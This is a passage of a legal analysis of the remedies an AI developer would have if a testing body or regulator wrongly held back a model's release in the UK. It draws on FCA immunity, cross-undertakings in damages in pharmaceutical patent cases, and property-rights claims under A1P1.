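A developer could do better where the testing body had been careless. If an AI Act copied the scheme, the developer would find causation much easier to show than a defrauded investor does, because the hold itself stopped the sales. The difficulty would be proving a clear and significant failure. Failing to check the logs would be a clear failure if the testing body's own procedures required the check. Whether it was significant is harder to say. Under the rules, repeated errors are an example of a significant failure, and a simple administrative mistake with limited financial impact is unlikely to qualify. This was a single mistake with a large impact, so it fits neither description. Even if the developer met both conditions, it would be asking for several weeks of revenue from a scheme under which payments are expected to be modest.

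### London Capital & Finance

The immunity attracted little public attention until London Capital & Finance collapsed in January 2019. The company had sold ordinary savers "mini-bonds", a form of high-risk loan to a business. About 11,000 bondholders reportedly lost more than £200 million, and they could not sue the FCA for failing to stop the company sooner.

The government commissioned an investigation by Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a former Court of Appeal judge. Her December 2020 report found that the way the FCA supervised the company had not allowed the regulator to fulfil its statutory objectives. The government then set up a compensation scheme, for which Parliament passed an Act in 2021. The scheme offered eligible bondholders 80% of their original investment, up to £68,000 each, at an expected cost of about £120 million. The payments were not damages, and ministers presented both the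 payments and the case as exceptional.

The immunity kept the claims in this case out of court, but it did not prevent political pressure to compensate the victims, and it moved the cost of compensation from the FCA, which is funded by industry fees, to the taxpayer. I would not expect an AI developer to benefit from similar pressure, because a large American company that has lost a month's sales attracts much less sympathy than a pensioner who has lost their savings.

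In November 2022 three Scottish National Party MPs (Peter Grant, Martin Docherty-Hughes and Owen Thompson, according to Scottish Financial News' *SNP MPs call for end to FCA's legal immunity*) proposed New Clause 16 to the Financial Services and Markets Bill. It would have allowed damages claims against regulators if a consumer had suffered material financial loss, the loss resulted from a prohibited activity within the regulator's remit, and the regulator had negligently failed to do enough to prevent an activity it knew or should have known about.

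In the committee debate, published as TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 16* (2022), MPs received the proposal more warmly than such proposals are usually received. Docherty-Hughes suggested that fines could help pay for claims, citing a recent £265 million fine on NatWest. Three Conservative MPs supported the principle but thought the drafting needed work. Stephen Hammond asked what would count as a "material" loss and how a court would decide whether the regulator had been negligent.

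The minister, Andrew Griffith, replied that "there may be something here". He offered to take advice and to ask the FCA how liability would change its conduct, and asked the MPs not to force a vote. Docherty-Hughes withdrew the clause. The Bill became law in 2023 with the immunity intact. However, the Act transferred the power to appoint the Commissioner to the Treasury and required the regulators to explain in their annual response why they had rejected any of her recommendations.

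Critics have kept pressing for the FCA's immunity to be removed. In November 2024 a cross-party group of MPs and peers recommended ending its immunity from civil liability to consumers (Morningstar, *The FCA is in Trouble. Here's Why*). The Treasury replied in January 2025 that it had noted the group's report, that earlier reviews had covered many of the issues, and that the FCA had already made significant changes (Parallel Parliament, *Financial Conduct Authority*, 2025). In April 2026 the Labour MP Ian Byrne told a debate on mis-sold business loans that the immunity "cannot stand" (Parallel Parliament, *Hidden Credit Liabilities*, 2026). His main proposal was to extend a new duty of candour to the FCA through the Hillsborough law, a Bill on the accountability of public officials.

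The Financial Services and Markets Bill began in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026. An amendment from Baroness Bowles would have an independent panel review the financial regulators every two to three years (UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026)). The panel could look at access to redress but could not decide individual complaints. In July the FCA was still citing its immunity as a reason for limiting compensation.

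Almost all of this campaign is about a regulator that did too little, whereas a developer under a wrongful hold complains that the regulator did too much. New Clause 16 would not have helped such a developer, because it covered only consumers who lost money to prohibited activities that the regulator had failed to prevent. If Parliament adopted a similar clause for AI, a testing body could be liable to the victims of a dangerous model that it carelessly let through, but not to a developer whose safe model it carelessly held back.

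### Regulators with and without immunity

The Prudential Regulation Authority has the same kind of protection as the FCA, and so does the Bank of England when it acts as a monetary authority. Parliament has also given it to some private companies. Under section 291 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, a "recognised body", such as an investment exchange or clearing house, is not liable in damages for its regulatory functions, with the same exceptions for bad faith and human rights. The protection does not cover the company's ordinary business. If the government ever licensed private laboratories to test AI models, section 291 would be a precedent for protecting their official work but not their other business.

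Immunity is less common outside finance. The health authority in *Jain* and the inspector in *Harris* had none, so they had to win by arguing that they owed no duty of care.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which can block mergers, and Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety, appear to have no general exemption comparable to paragraph 25, though they have some narrower protection. For example, the Enterprise Act 2002 prevents companies from suing the CMA for defamation over its merger decisions and reports. A testing body might want at least this protection from defamation claims, since publishing a finding that a model is dangerous could damage the developer's reputation even if no hold followed.

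The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency is in yet another legal position because it is an executive agency of the health department and therefore part of the Crown, the legal term for central government.

This comparison weakens the argument that a testing body needs immunity, because other regulators make decisions worth a great deal of money without it. But it doesn't help developers much either, since the ordinary limits of negligence law still protect those regulators.

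### The AI Security Institute's position today

The AI Security Institute is also part of a government department and not a separate body in law. Until 1947, nobody could sue the Crown for a civil wrong such as negligence. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 changed that by making the Crown liable for the wrongs of its servants and agents, broadly as if it were a private employer. Stephen Hammond made this contrast in the 2022 debate, noting that the government can face damages claims that the FCA cannot. (Hammond called the FCA's protection "Crown immunity", which is a misnomer, because the FCA is not part of the Crown and gets its protection from paragraph 25.)

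A developer with a claim against the Institute would therefore sue the department responsible for it. The 1947 Act removes a barrier to the claim but does not create a duty of care, so a developer that lost sales because of a careless test report would still have to overcome *Harris v Evans*.

The Institute cannot order a hold, so the most realistic risk it faces at present is a claim over leaked information. If its staff leaked a developer's unreleased model or trade secrets, the developer could sue for breach of confidence, and perhaps for breach of the testing agreement. The developer could also ask an MP to refer a complaint to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who can recommend that a government department pay compensation but cannot order it to.

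Parliament could change this by turning the Institute into a separate statutory regulator. If it also copied paragraph 25, developers would face a more powerful body and have fewer rights against it than they have now. If Parliament left the decision to hold a release with a minister, the minister would remain subject to the 1947 Act unless the new statute provided otherwise. A developer might then be able to sue over the order, but not over the mistaken test report behind it.

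## Who pays when a court orders the hold?

If a judge stops a launch and the order later proves unjustified, whoever asked for the order has to cover the losses only if they gave the court a cross-undertaking in damages. Private companies nearly always have to give one. Public bodies enforcing the law usually don't, so if a court delayed a model's release at a testing body's request, the developer would normally bear its own loss.

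That would deprive the developer of a valuable form of no-fault compensation, the cross-undertaking, which English courts have required from private claimants since the first half of the 19th century.

### How a cross-undertaking works

The applicant gives the undertaking when it obtains the injunction, before anyone knows who is right. The current rule is in Part 25 of the Civil Procedure Rules, which apply in England and Wales. *The Civil Procedure (Amendment) Rules 2025* replaced the old Part 25 on 6 April 2025. According to LexisNexis' *Interim and final injunctions*, the changes were not meant to alter the law materially.

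Under rule 25.9, an interim injunction must contain the applicant's undertaking to pay any damages the respondent suffers that the court thinks the applicant should pay, unless the court orders otherwise. The judge must also consider whether the undertaking should cover other people whom the order might harm, such as customers. In some environmental claims, the judge has to bear in mind that an undertaking could make the case too expensive to continue. The rule contains no exception for public bodies, whose special treatment comes from earlier judgments about when a court should order otherwise.

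The applicant owes the undertaking to the court, not to the other side, so breaking it is contempt of court, not breach of contract, as deputy judge Tappin (2025) explained in *Sandoz AG & Ors v Bayer Intellectual Property GmbH & Ors*. Only the companies that the undertaking covers can benefit. In a 2006 case, SmithKline Beecham had promised to compensate certain companies in the Apotex group, and two Canadian companies in the group recovered nothing because the undertaking didn't cover them. An American AI developer that sells in Britain through an Irish subsidiary would want the order to name both companies.

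The court usually decides after the trial whether to enforce the undertaking. According to Lord Mance (2013) in *The Financial Services Authority v Sinaloa Gold plc and others*, the Supreme Court's leading decision on undertakings by public bodies, a court that should not have granted the injunction ordinarily orders an inquiry into damages, even if the applicant was not at fault. It can refuse if the respondent's own conduct would make payment unfair.

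Once the court decides to enforce the undertaking, it has no discretion over how to measure the loss. It treats the applicant as if it had contracted not to stop the respondent from doing what the injunction prohibited, and calculates how much worse off the respondent is because of the order.

### What delayed medicines have cost

Patent disputes over medicines are the closest parallel to an unjustified hold on an AI model where the cost of the delay has been calculated. Typically, a company is about to sell a generic medicine (a cheaper copy of a branded drug) in the UK, and the brand's owner obtains an injunction that keeps it off the market until the court decides whether the patent is valid. If the court finds the patent invalid, the owner has to pay for the losses the delay caused.

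In 2006 the French company Servier was selling perindopril, a treatment for high blood pressure, in the UK for about £11 a pack. Its basic patent had expired, but it held a second patent on a supposedly new form of the drug. The generic company Apotex thought this patent was plainly invalid and launched its own version on 28 July. In six days it sold 529,751 packs at an average of £7.79. Servier then obtained an injunction, partly by persuading the judge that Apotex's losses would be easier to calculate than Servier's. Eleven months later the High Court held the patent invalid and let Apotex back onto the market.

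At the inquiry, Apotex claimed as much as £27 million. Servier put the loss at £400,000, although it had paid another company about £10 million to stay out of the same market. In *Les Laboratoires Servier & Anor v Apotex Inc & Ors*, Mr Justice Norris (2008) had to estimate how eleven months of trading that never took place would have gone.

Servier argued that Apotex had lost only eleven months of sales in a crowded market like the one that followed the 2007 judgment. Norris held that Apotex would have had a head start, because in 2006 the patent still looked valid and few competitors would have risked selling against it. It was harder to decide how Servier would have reacted. It might have competed with Apotex on its own, keeping prices fairly high in the hope of winning at trial, or it might have given up on its monopoly and supplied other generic companies as well, which would have pushed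 prices down. Norris thought the first reaction twice as likely as the second, estimated Apotex's lost profit in each case, and weighted the two figures by their probability.

| Servier's likely reaction | Assumed price per pack | Apotex's market share | Apotex's lost profit | Probability | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete with Apotex alone | £6.50 | 50% | £22.5 million | 67% | £15.08 million |
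| Also supply other generic companies | £4.47 | 28% | £7.9 million | 33% | £2.61 million |

The total came to £17.68 million, which Norris rounded down to £17.5 million because the method could deliver only "broad justice". He had little sympathy for Servier's complaint about the uncertainty, since Servier had won the injunction by telling the court that this loss was the easier one to calculate. Servier had also declined to produce sales figures that might have supported its case.

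In 2011 a judge ordered Apotex to repay the money because it had made the tablets in Canada, where they infringed a valid patent, as EIP's *Cross undertaking for damages negated by extra-national infringement* explains. The Court of Appeal reversed that order in 2012, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal in 2014.

The other major award went to the Slovenian company Krka and its partner Consilient Health. In 2010 AstraZeneca obtained an injunction that kept their generic version of its stomach drug Nexium off the market for around a year, until another generic company, Ranbaxy, won a case over the same patent. The judge said the market had by then been "completely transformed" (Life Sciences IP Review, *Generic KRKA to receive damages in Nexium case*). Ranbaxy, Mylan and Teva were selling generic versions, and AstraZeneca had launched one of its own with a partner.

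Krka's main complaint was that it had lost the advantage of being first. AstraZeneca valued that advantage at £6 million and Krka at £32 million, according to Carpmaels & Ransford's *Financial pitfalls associated with an interim injunction*. Mr Justice Sales found no comparable launch to use as a guide, so he relied on NHS medicine managers' evidence about likely sales and applied a discount for uncertainty. He awarded Krka more than £27 million. The Court of Appeal upheld the award in 2015, and 8 New Square's *AstraZeneca AB & Anor v KRKA dd Novo Mesto & Anor* (2015) describes the award as the largest the Patents Court had ever made on such an inquiry.

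Part of the dispute was about whether AstraZeneca would have cut its price to compete. JIPLP's *Assessing damages due under a cross-undertaking in damages* (2014) recounts that this depended partly on how a UK price cut would affect AstraZeneca's prices abroad. The company had brought no evidence of that effect, so the judge assumed it would not have cut the price at all. A public body that had to pay for a month's delay to an AI model would be in a worse position than AstraZeneca, because the sum would depend on how rival developers would have responded, and the body would have no access to their plans.

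Both awards were for about a year's delay. The delay in the rivaroxaban case, in which Sandoz is claiming against Bayer, was closer in length to a four-week hold. In March 2024 a judge stopped several companies from launching generic versions of Bayer's drug, expecting the order to last nine or ten days. Further orders extended it, and Sandoz was off the market from 2 April to 16 May. Sandoz is asking for about £3.9 million in its conventional claim for lost profits.

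Sandoz also tried to recover the profits that Bayer made during those six weeks. In September 2025 Tappin struck out that part of the claim, holding that a cross-undertaking covers only what the respondent lost. An October ruling in the case also excluded allegations of dishonesty by Bayer from the calculation, because they had no connection with Sandoz's loss (Solicitors Journal's *Sandoz v Bayer*).

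Short injunctions also added up in AstraZeneca's 2025 dispute with Glenmark, Teva and others over the diabetes drug dapagliflozin. The High Court held the patent invalid on 28 April, but AstraZeneca obtained one brief injunction after another while it tried to appeal. *Lessons from dapagliflozin in the UK* (2026), by Pinsent Masons, which acted for Teva, calculates that the generic companies lost just over three months and that AstraZeneca sold about £100 million of the drug in that time. The generic companies' own loss may be far smaller than that revenue.

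### Why public bodies are treated differently

Before the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, the Crown never had to give a cross-undertaking. The Act removed the justification for that privilege, and in *Hoffmann-La Roche v Secretary of State for Trade and Industry* (1975) the House of Lords had to decide what rule should replace it.

In 1973 the government made an order capping the prices of certain tranquillisers. Hoffmann-La Roche said the order was invalid and threatened to charge more, so the government sought an injunction to enforce it. A majority of the law lords granted one without a cross-undertaking, because both Houses of Parliament had approved the order, an injunction was the only way to enforce it, and taxpayers would have had to honour any undertaking. Lord Diplock thought courts should decide whether to require an undertaking based on the circumstances of each case, with no rigid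 rule either way. Lord Wilberforce dissented, pointing out that the NHS bought these drugs, so the state would have profited from an unjustified injunction if the cap turned out to be invalid.

*Kirklees Metropolitan Borough Council v Wickes Building Supplies* (1993) extended the same approach to other public authorities. The council wanted to enforce the Sunday trading laws against a chain of DIY shops. Lord Goff reasoned that the Crown received special treatment because its job was to enforce the law, and that anyone else with that job should receive it too. An independent testing body would therefore qualify for it even if it were not part of the government.

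The question came back in *Sinaloa Gold*. In December 2010 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, froze the assets of a company that it accused of selling shares illegally. The company had six accounts at Barclays. The FSA meant to offer no cross-undertaking, but by mistake the order included a promise to compensate third parties for both their costs and their losses. When the FSA tried to remove the promise about losses, Barclays objected. All five Supreme Court judges sided with the FSA. Lord Mance's reasoning runs as follows:

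1. A private claimant chooses to go to court for its own benefit. If it wants an order that could harm someone else, it should be ready to back its case with its own money.
2. A public authority enforces the law for everyone, often because it has a duty to, and has only the money it was given for that work.
3. English law provides no general compensation for losses caused by official action, and the end of an injunction does not mean that the authority was wrong to apply for it.
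4. Courts therefore have a choice. They can accept that the risk of deterring or burdening public authorities is relevant, or they can expect authorities to stake public funds on their cases. *Hoffmann-La Roche* had made the first choice, and Barclays did not directly attack that decision.
5. The starting point is therefore that the authority gives no undertaking, and a judge needs a reason in the particular case to require one.

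Lord Mance also pointed out that the FSA could freeze an authorised firm's assets without going to court, and that its statutory immunity would then protect it from claims. It would be odd to make the FSA pay only when it had asked a judge for the freeze. The immunity did not decide the case by itself, because a cross-undertaking is a promise to the court and not an ordinary liability in damages.

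The third premise, the absence of fault, cannot explain why public bodies should be treated differently, because a private company that applies for an injunction in good faith has also done nothing wrong and still has to pay. (Norris made a similar observation about Servier.) The argument therefore has to rest on the first two premises and on the fear that officials would hold back. Lord Mance cited earlier judges in support of that fear, but no evidence about how regulators behave.

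Against this, Barclays' barrister relied on an article by the legal scholar Adrian Zuckerman, who thought that having to give a cross-undertaking could make authorities take more care before interfering with someone's liberty. The judgment contains no direct answer to this, but Lord Mance did accept another of Zuckerman's criticisms, that a strong case is a poor reason to excuse an authority from giving an undertaking. The undertaking matters only if the case fails, so an authority with a strong case has little to fear from giving one.

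This concession helps Barclays more than it helps an AI developer. A financial regulator that freezes assets should usually be fairly confident that somebody has broken the law. A testing body may be right to stop a model that has only a one in five chance of being very dangerous, because the harm could be so great. Four out of five such holds would prove unnecessary, and if the body had given cross-undertakings, it might have to pay for those holds even if it had been careful.

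### Costs, losses and the exceptions

The FSA accepted that it should pay Barclays's reasonable costs, such as the expense of finding out which accounts the order covered. Barclays argued that it made no sense for the FSA to cover costs but not losses. Lord Mance thought the distinction practical, because such costs are specific and fairly small, while an open-ended promise to cover everyone's losses might deter a regulator. If a court ordered a hold on an AI model, a cloud company might therefore recover what it spent on taking the model out of its catalogue, but not the margin it would have earned from selling access.

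Judges do sometimes require a public body to give a full undertaking. In *Customs and Excise Commissioners v Anchor Foods* (1999), Customs had a tax claim against a company and wanted to stop it from going ahead with an imminent sale of its business to a new company. Mr Justice Neuberger agreed that it would not ordinarily be right to ask Customs for a cross-undertaking, but ordered one because the facts were unusual. Customs was protecting money it said it was owed, much as a private creditor might, and the sale price had been independently assessed.

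In *Attorney-General v Wright* (1988), the Attorney-General sued to recover a charity's property. The judge required the charity's receiver to give an undertaking, payable out of the charity's funds, because the charity stood to gain from the case.

Under *Hoffmann-La Roche*, the ordinary rule still applies to the Crown when it sues to protect its own property or contracts. This could matter to the AI Security Institute even before Parliament gives anyone a power to order holds. Suppose a developer promised in its testing agreement not to launch until the Institute finished its tests, then announced an early launch. The government could seek an injunction to enforce the agreement, but it should expect to give a cross-undertaking because it would be relying on a contract like any other party.

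### A testing body asks for an injunction

Now suppose that Parliament has made it unlawful to release certain large models until a testing body clears them, and that the body can enforce the ban only by going to court. The body applies for an injunction on the Friday before the launch on Monday 1 March.

An applicant normally has to give at least three days' notice of the hearing. The testing body can apply with less notice if it reasonably believes there is a good reason, but it has to try to tell the developer unless secrecy is essential. If the judge grants the order without proper notice, the order must include a date for a second hearing where the developer can argue its side.

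The judge would probably begin with the four questions about interim injunctions that Lord Justice Arnold (2025) set out in *Astrazeneca AB & Anor v Glenmark Pharmaceuticals Europe Limited*. Does the applicant have a real prospect of winning at trial? If the judge refused the injunction, could money make up for the applicant's loss? If the judge granted it, could a payment under the cross-undertaking make up for the respondent's loss? If the answers leave doubt, where does the balance lie?

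The testing body should find the first two questions fairly easy, because the model is large, the body has not cleared it, and damages paid to a regulator would not help a hospital that somebody had attacked with the model. In a private case, the third question would be a serious problem for an applicant that offered no undertaking, because the respondent would have no remedy. Under *Sinaloa Gold*, the public body need not offer one, so the judge weighs the developer's loss along with the other factors. Lord Mance reminded judges that this loss may go uncompensated even if the injunction proves unjustified.

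When the balance is otherwise even, courts tend to preserve the status quo, and on that Friday the model is not yet on sale. The testing body would probably get its order without giving a cross-undertaking.

The second hearing is the developer's chance to ask for one. Lord Mance expected anyone who fears a loss to come forward at this stage and explain it, and said that the court could then make any extension of the injunction conditional on an undertaking. The developer could use several arguments:

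- If it says that the model is too small for the Act to cover, it can cite Lord Cross in *Hoffmann-La Roche*. He thought an undertaking might be fair when the defendant accepts that the law is valid but denies that it prohibits what the defendant is doing.
- It can offer to accept a limit, say £2 million for the whole of March. This would answer the worry about open-ended liability, and a judge might find it hard to see why a body with a budget like the AI Security Institute's could not take the risk.
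- It can cite the law lords' wish in *Jain* for a power to require cross-undertakings.

None of these is sure to work. If the Act also let the testing body order holds itself and gave it immunity for them, the body would repeat Lord Mance's point that it should not be worse off for going to court. If an injunction were the body's only means of enforcement, it would rely on *Hoffmann-La Roche*, where that was a reason to excuse the government from giving a cross-undertaking.

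Suppose the judge nevertheless requires an undertaking limited to £2 million, and the test result again turns out to depend on the password that the testers left in a file. To be compensated, the developer would have to persuade the court that the injunction should not have been granted, and then prove what it would have earned in March. It would not need to prove that the testers owed it a duty of care or were careless.

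The first step, proving that the hold was a mistake, is harder than in a patent case, where a trial settles whether the patent was valid. Once the testing body has cleared the model, nobody has much reason to go to trial, and the clearance alone does not prove that the hold was wrong. The undertaking doesn't make this easier to prove, but it does mean that a judge decides whether the hold was a mistake.

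The wording of the Act could also defeat the claim. If the Act prohibits releasing a large model before the testing body has cleared it, the developer would have broken the law by launching on 1 March, however safe the model was. The injunction would then have been correct even though the test result was wrong. If the Act instead prohibits releasing a dangerous model, the password matters a great deal to whether the injunction was correct.

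A developer could offer to delay release in return for a cross-undertaking from the testing body, which would be cheaper than a contested hearing. Glenmark agreed not to launch while it waited for a judge to hear AstraZeneca's application, and AstraZeneca gave it a cross-undertaking in return. If the testing body refused, the developer could at least tell the judge that it had offered to wait.

### A developer asks a court to suspend a hold

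If the testing body orders the hold itself, the developer is the one that has to go to court. It would apply for judicial review and ask for an interim injunction suspending the hold until the judge decides the case.

Lord Diplock said in *Hoffmann-La Roche* that anyone who resists an apparently valid statutory order must show a "strong prima facie case" that it is invalid, meaning a case that looks strong on first examination. A court might well expect the same of a developer. The developer could perhaps show within a few days that its model falls below the size limit, but a dispute over how to interpret a safety test would be much harder to win that quickly.

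The developer is now the applicant, so it has to give the cross-undertaking. The ordinary promise to compensate the respondent would be worth very little, because the testing body loses no money if a dangerous model goes on sale. Rule 25.9 requires the judge to consider whether the developer should also promise to compensate the people at risk, who are not parties to the case.

The dapagliflozin dispute offers a precedent. An injunction against generic medicines costs the NHS money because it must keep paying for the expensive brand. In March 2025 the UK's health authorities wrote to the judge and proposed wording for an undertaking in their favour (High Court's *Astrazeneca AB & Anor v Glenmark Pharmaceuticals Europe Limited*), and AstraZeneca agreed to give the NHS one. An AI developer could make a similar promise to hospitals, or to companies that suffer cyberattacks carried out with the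 model's help.

Such a promise could expose the developer to enormous claims and still be of little use to the victims, since no sum would fully compensate for deaths. The NHS knows roughly what it paid for dapagliflozin, but a hospital hit by an attack in March would have to show that the attackers used this model and could not have done the same damage with another one.

The judge would probably care more about practical conditions than about money. Glenmark was allowed to deliver about 175,000 packs of its drug to wholesalers while its case continued, provided the wholesalers did not sell them on. A developer could similarly ask to install its model on cloud companies' servers without opening it to customers, so that it could launch within hours if it won. It might also offer to sell only to customers it had checked and to keep its filters against hacking requests on. If it planned to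 publish the model's weights, a court would be very unlikely to suspend the hold, because nobody can recall the copies.

Short holds may be the hardest to suspend. The judge who blocked generic versions of rivaroxaban gave more weight to preserving the status quo because the injunction was meant to last only days. The same reasoning would favour leaving a four-week hold in place, even though suspending it might be the developer's only chance to avoid the loss.

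### The American rule

Rule 65(c) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure generally requires anyone seeking a preliminary injunction to provide security, usually a bond, for the losses of a party that the court wrongly restrains. The United States, its officers and its agencies are exempt, whereas an English judge can still require a public body to give an undertaking when the facts justify it, as in *Anchor Foods*.

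The difference could affect a draft AI bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A judge would examine the evidence before the hold took effect. But unless the bill changed the ordinary rule, the government would not have to put up money in case the judge was wrong.

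## When do human rights require compensation?

A developer that cannot win in negligence, has no evidence of bad faith and holds no cross-undertaking can still argue that the hold breached its right to property under A1P1. An immunity like the FCA's would not block this claim. The claim has a reasonable chance of success if the hold was unlawful, although compensation may cover only part of the loss. If the hold was lawful but mistaken, the claim will usually fail.

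Lord Carnwath explained A1P1's three rules in the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Mott) v Environment Agency* (2018). Everyone, companies included, is entitled to enjoy their possessions peacefully. The state may deprive someone of a possession only in the public interest and on conditions set by law. It may also act in the general interest to control how people use their property. Whichever rule applies, the interference must be lawful, have a legitimate aim and strike a fair balance between the interests of the public and those of the owner.

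The Human Rights Act 1998 lets UK courts enforce A1P1, the European Convention's protection of property, against public bodies. A court would first consider what the developer owned when the hold began.

### Signed contracts and hoped-for customers

The leading case on what a business owns concerns solar panels. In April 2010 the government began paying for electricity from new panels at up to 43.3p per kilowatt hour, fixed for 25 years. Panels then became much cheaper, and the scheme attracted far more installations than its budget allowed. On 31 October 2011 the Department of Energy and Climate Change proposed roughly halving the long-term rate for anyone whose panels were not running by 12 December. It had led investors to expect the old rate until April 2012.

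In January 2012 the Court of Appeal ruled that the department had no power to do this, and the department never did. But by then installers had abandoned many projects they could not finish in six weeks. Nineteen companies sued for a total of about £195 million in what became *Breyer*.

One of them, HomeSun, had sent leases to 5,703 potential customers and expected 3,415 of them to end up with panels. Another 1,774 customers had signed leases that HomeSun had not yet signed. Both sides had signed a further 1,974 leases, but the panels were not yet running. The trial judge held that only the leases signed by both sides were clearly possessions. A lease signed only by the customer counted only if it was already legally binding, and the leases that nobody had signed were "a hope and no more".

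HomeSun argued that the leases it was about to sign already had a value, because anyone buying its business that October would have paid something for them. In the Court of Appeal's *Dept for Energy and Climate Change and Breyer Group PLC & oths* (2015), Lord Dyson agreed that this made economic sense but upheld the trial judge's classification. The European Court of Human Rights consistently protects marketable goodwill, meaning the reputation and customer base that a business has built up and could sell, but not income that it only expects to earn. This distinction is awkward because the price of any business depends on what buyers expect it to earn. Lord Justice Rix had suggested in an earlier case that the distinction might be unworkable.

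A developer's position at the start of a hold on 1 March might look like this:

| What the developer has | Closest example in the case law | Is it a possession? |
|---|---|---|
| A contract with a hospital group, signed by both sides, for access from 1 March | Lease signed by both sides | Yes |
| A contract that a bank has signed but the developer has not | Lease signed only by the customer | Probably not, unless it already binds both sides |
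| A public body's promise that the developer is its preferred bidder | Prospective contract | No |
| An expectation that 50,000 people will subscribe in March | Lease sent out but not signed | No |
| Existing British customers for its older models | Established clientele | Probably, if the customer base has a market value |

A contract can count as an asset even if the customer could easily cancel it. According to UK Human Rights Blog (2014), the government wanted the trial judge in *Breyer* to examine whether each contract was enforceable, but the judge treated every signed contract as an asset, whatever its termination terms.

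The unreleased model should also count as a possession, since the developer already owns the files and whatever intellectual property exists in them. But this doesn't help much with lost sales, because the developer still owns the model during the hold and the loss is mainly income it had hoped to earn. The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar claim from a British firearms distributor after Parliament banned handguns. The company described the fall in the value of its business as lost goodwill, but the court held that A1P1 did not cover the part that depended on future income.

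These rules favour established companies. A start-up launching its first model has few signed contracts and no existing customers, so it may have almost nothing to claim for, even though a month without revenue could harm it more than it would harm a large rival.

Foreign companies can claim, because A1P1 protects "every natural or legal person", and the largest claim described below came from an Iranian bank. But the company that suffered the loss has to bring the claim. New Law Journal's *Terrorism* (2016) reports that the Iranian bank could not claim for earnings lost by another bank in which it had a 60% stake, because that bank could have sued for itself. An American developer that sells in the UK through a subsidiary should therefore make the subsidiary a claimant too.

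### Taking property and controlling its use

A binding order not to sell a model plainly interferes with the developer's contracts, and announcing one may be enough. In *Breyer*, Lord Dyson rejected the government's argument that a mere proposal could not interfere with anyone's property, because the proposal had in practice made the installers' business unviable. If a minister announced a hold on a particular model for next month and its customers cancelled, the developer might have a claim even if the order never came. Lord Dyson accepted that some interferences are too short to count, which might defeat a claim over a hold of a day or two, but four weeks is probably long enough.

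The court would then ask whether the hold took the developer's property or only controlled how the developer could use it. The state normally has to pay when it takes property. If it takes a farmer's field to build a road, the public gains the road, so the public covers the farmer's loss through compensation. Controls on use leave the owner with the property, and they often apply to many people. The state could regulate very little if it had to compensate everyone whose income fell because of a regulation.

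Even a severe loss of income does not normally turn a control on the use of property into a taking. In 2004 the Court of Appeal rejected a human rights claim by a company that owned a stretch of canal with protected wildlife. Conservation officials had paid the company £19,000 a year not to develop fishing and boating there. Parliament then changed the law to let officials restrict such activities without paying.

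A four-week hold is a control on use, because the developer still owns the model, can sell it in other countries and can launch it in Britain in April. If the hold was otherwise lawful, the developer would be entitled to compensation only in exceptional circumstances. The best example of such circumstances involves a salmon fishery.

### Mr Mott's salmon

Nigel Mott had caught salmon in the Severn Estuary since 1975, using an old method of trapping them in rows of conical baskets. He held a lease of the fishing rights and caught about 600 salmon a year, worth roughly £60,000. The Environment Agency was worried about salmon stocks and at first paid him and his fellow tenant not to fish, giving them £30,000 for the 2004 season, the same for 2010, and £35,000 for 2011.

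From 2011, a change in the law let the Agency limit how many fish Mott caught. It set limits of 30 salmon for 2012, 23 for 2013 and 24 for 2014, and paid him no compensation. It based the limits on the catches of the smallest fisheries, some of them run as a hobby, so Mott, who fished for a living, lost by far the most.

The trial judge thought the limits were irrational and breached A1P1. The Court of Appeal disagreed about irrationality, so the only remaining objection before the Supreme Court was the lack of compensation. The justices unanimously found for Mott because the limits had removed at least 95% of the benefit of his fishing right and the Agency had never considered the effect on his livelihood, so they did not need to decide whether the Agency had taken his property or controlled its use.

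Lord Carnwath stressed that the case was exceptional and that A1P1 "gives no general expectation of compensation" for environmental controls. He added that courts should give weight to an authority's assessment of the fair balance if the authority has properly considered the question. A testing body could therefore reduce its risk by asking the developer what it would lose before ordering a hold, and recording why it thinks the danger outweighs those losses.

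An ordinary hold is very different from Mott's case. If a model would otherwise have sold for a year before a newer one replaced it, a four-week hold takes away about 8% of its sales period in the UK and none elsewhere. If the hold lasted six months and the model would have been obsolete after seven, the developer would lose most of the model's UK value. A British company with a single product and no foreign customers might then have a good claim, especially if the testing body had never considered whether the company would survive the hold.

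When the case returned to the High Court, the Agency argued that it could lawfully have limited Mott to 60 fish a year. On that basis he had lost £10,990, though the Agency was willing to accept an award of £20,000. The judge instead compared the limits with Mott's normal catch of about 623 fish and awarded him £187,278. According to Kingsley Napley's *In deep water* (2019), the judge thought it unjust to let the state reduce its liability by "in effect backdating a later decision".

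This part of the ruling could help a developer if the testing body refused to hear its side but says it would have ordered the same hold anyway. That argument would normally leave the testing body with little to pay. The developer could cite *Mott* in reply, although it is only a High Court decision, and the Agency had offered no evidence for its figure of 60 fish. A judge might be less generous to a developer whose model really was dangerous.

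### The regulator that misread a contract

In 2007 the energy company Infinis acquired Welbeck and Candles, two sites for generating electricity from landfill gas. Each came with a contract to sell the electricity under an old subsidy scheme once certain conditions had been met, with a final deadline of 31 December 2008. Welbeck was late, and Candles had enough gas for only about a third of the planned output. Infinis refused to extend the deadline again, so the contracts lapsed.

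Infinis then applied to Ofgem, the energy regulator, to join a newer scheme that gave generators certificates for renewable electricity. Generators could sell these certificates to electricity suppliers. A site still tied to an unfinished project under the old scheme could not join.

Under the old contracts, all but a few clauses would be "of no force and effect" after the deadline. One surviving clause required the owner to make reasonable efforts to finish the project. In March 2010 Ofgem refused both applications. It considered that the old arrangements still existed, partly because Infinis had not shown that it had made those efforts.

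Mr Justice Lindblom disagreed in the High Court case *Infinis Plc Infinis (Re-Gen) Ltd v Gas & Electricity Markets Authority* (2011). He held that the old arrangements had ended because no obligation to sell or supply electricity remained, and that whether Infinis had tried hard enough was irrelevant. Ofgem had acted in good faith but misapplied the law. Its refusal breached A1P1 because the scheme entitled Infinis to the certificates.

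Lindblom held that Infinis was entitled to damages because quashing the refusal would not have been enough, as Infinis could no longer sell the certificates for the year to March 2009. Ofgem warned that many other companies might bring similar claims, but Lindblom did not think this was a good reason to refuse damages.

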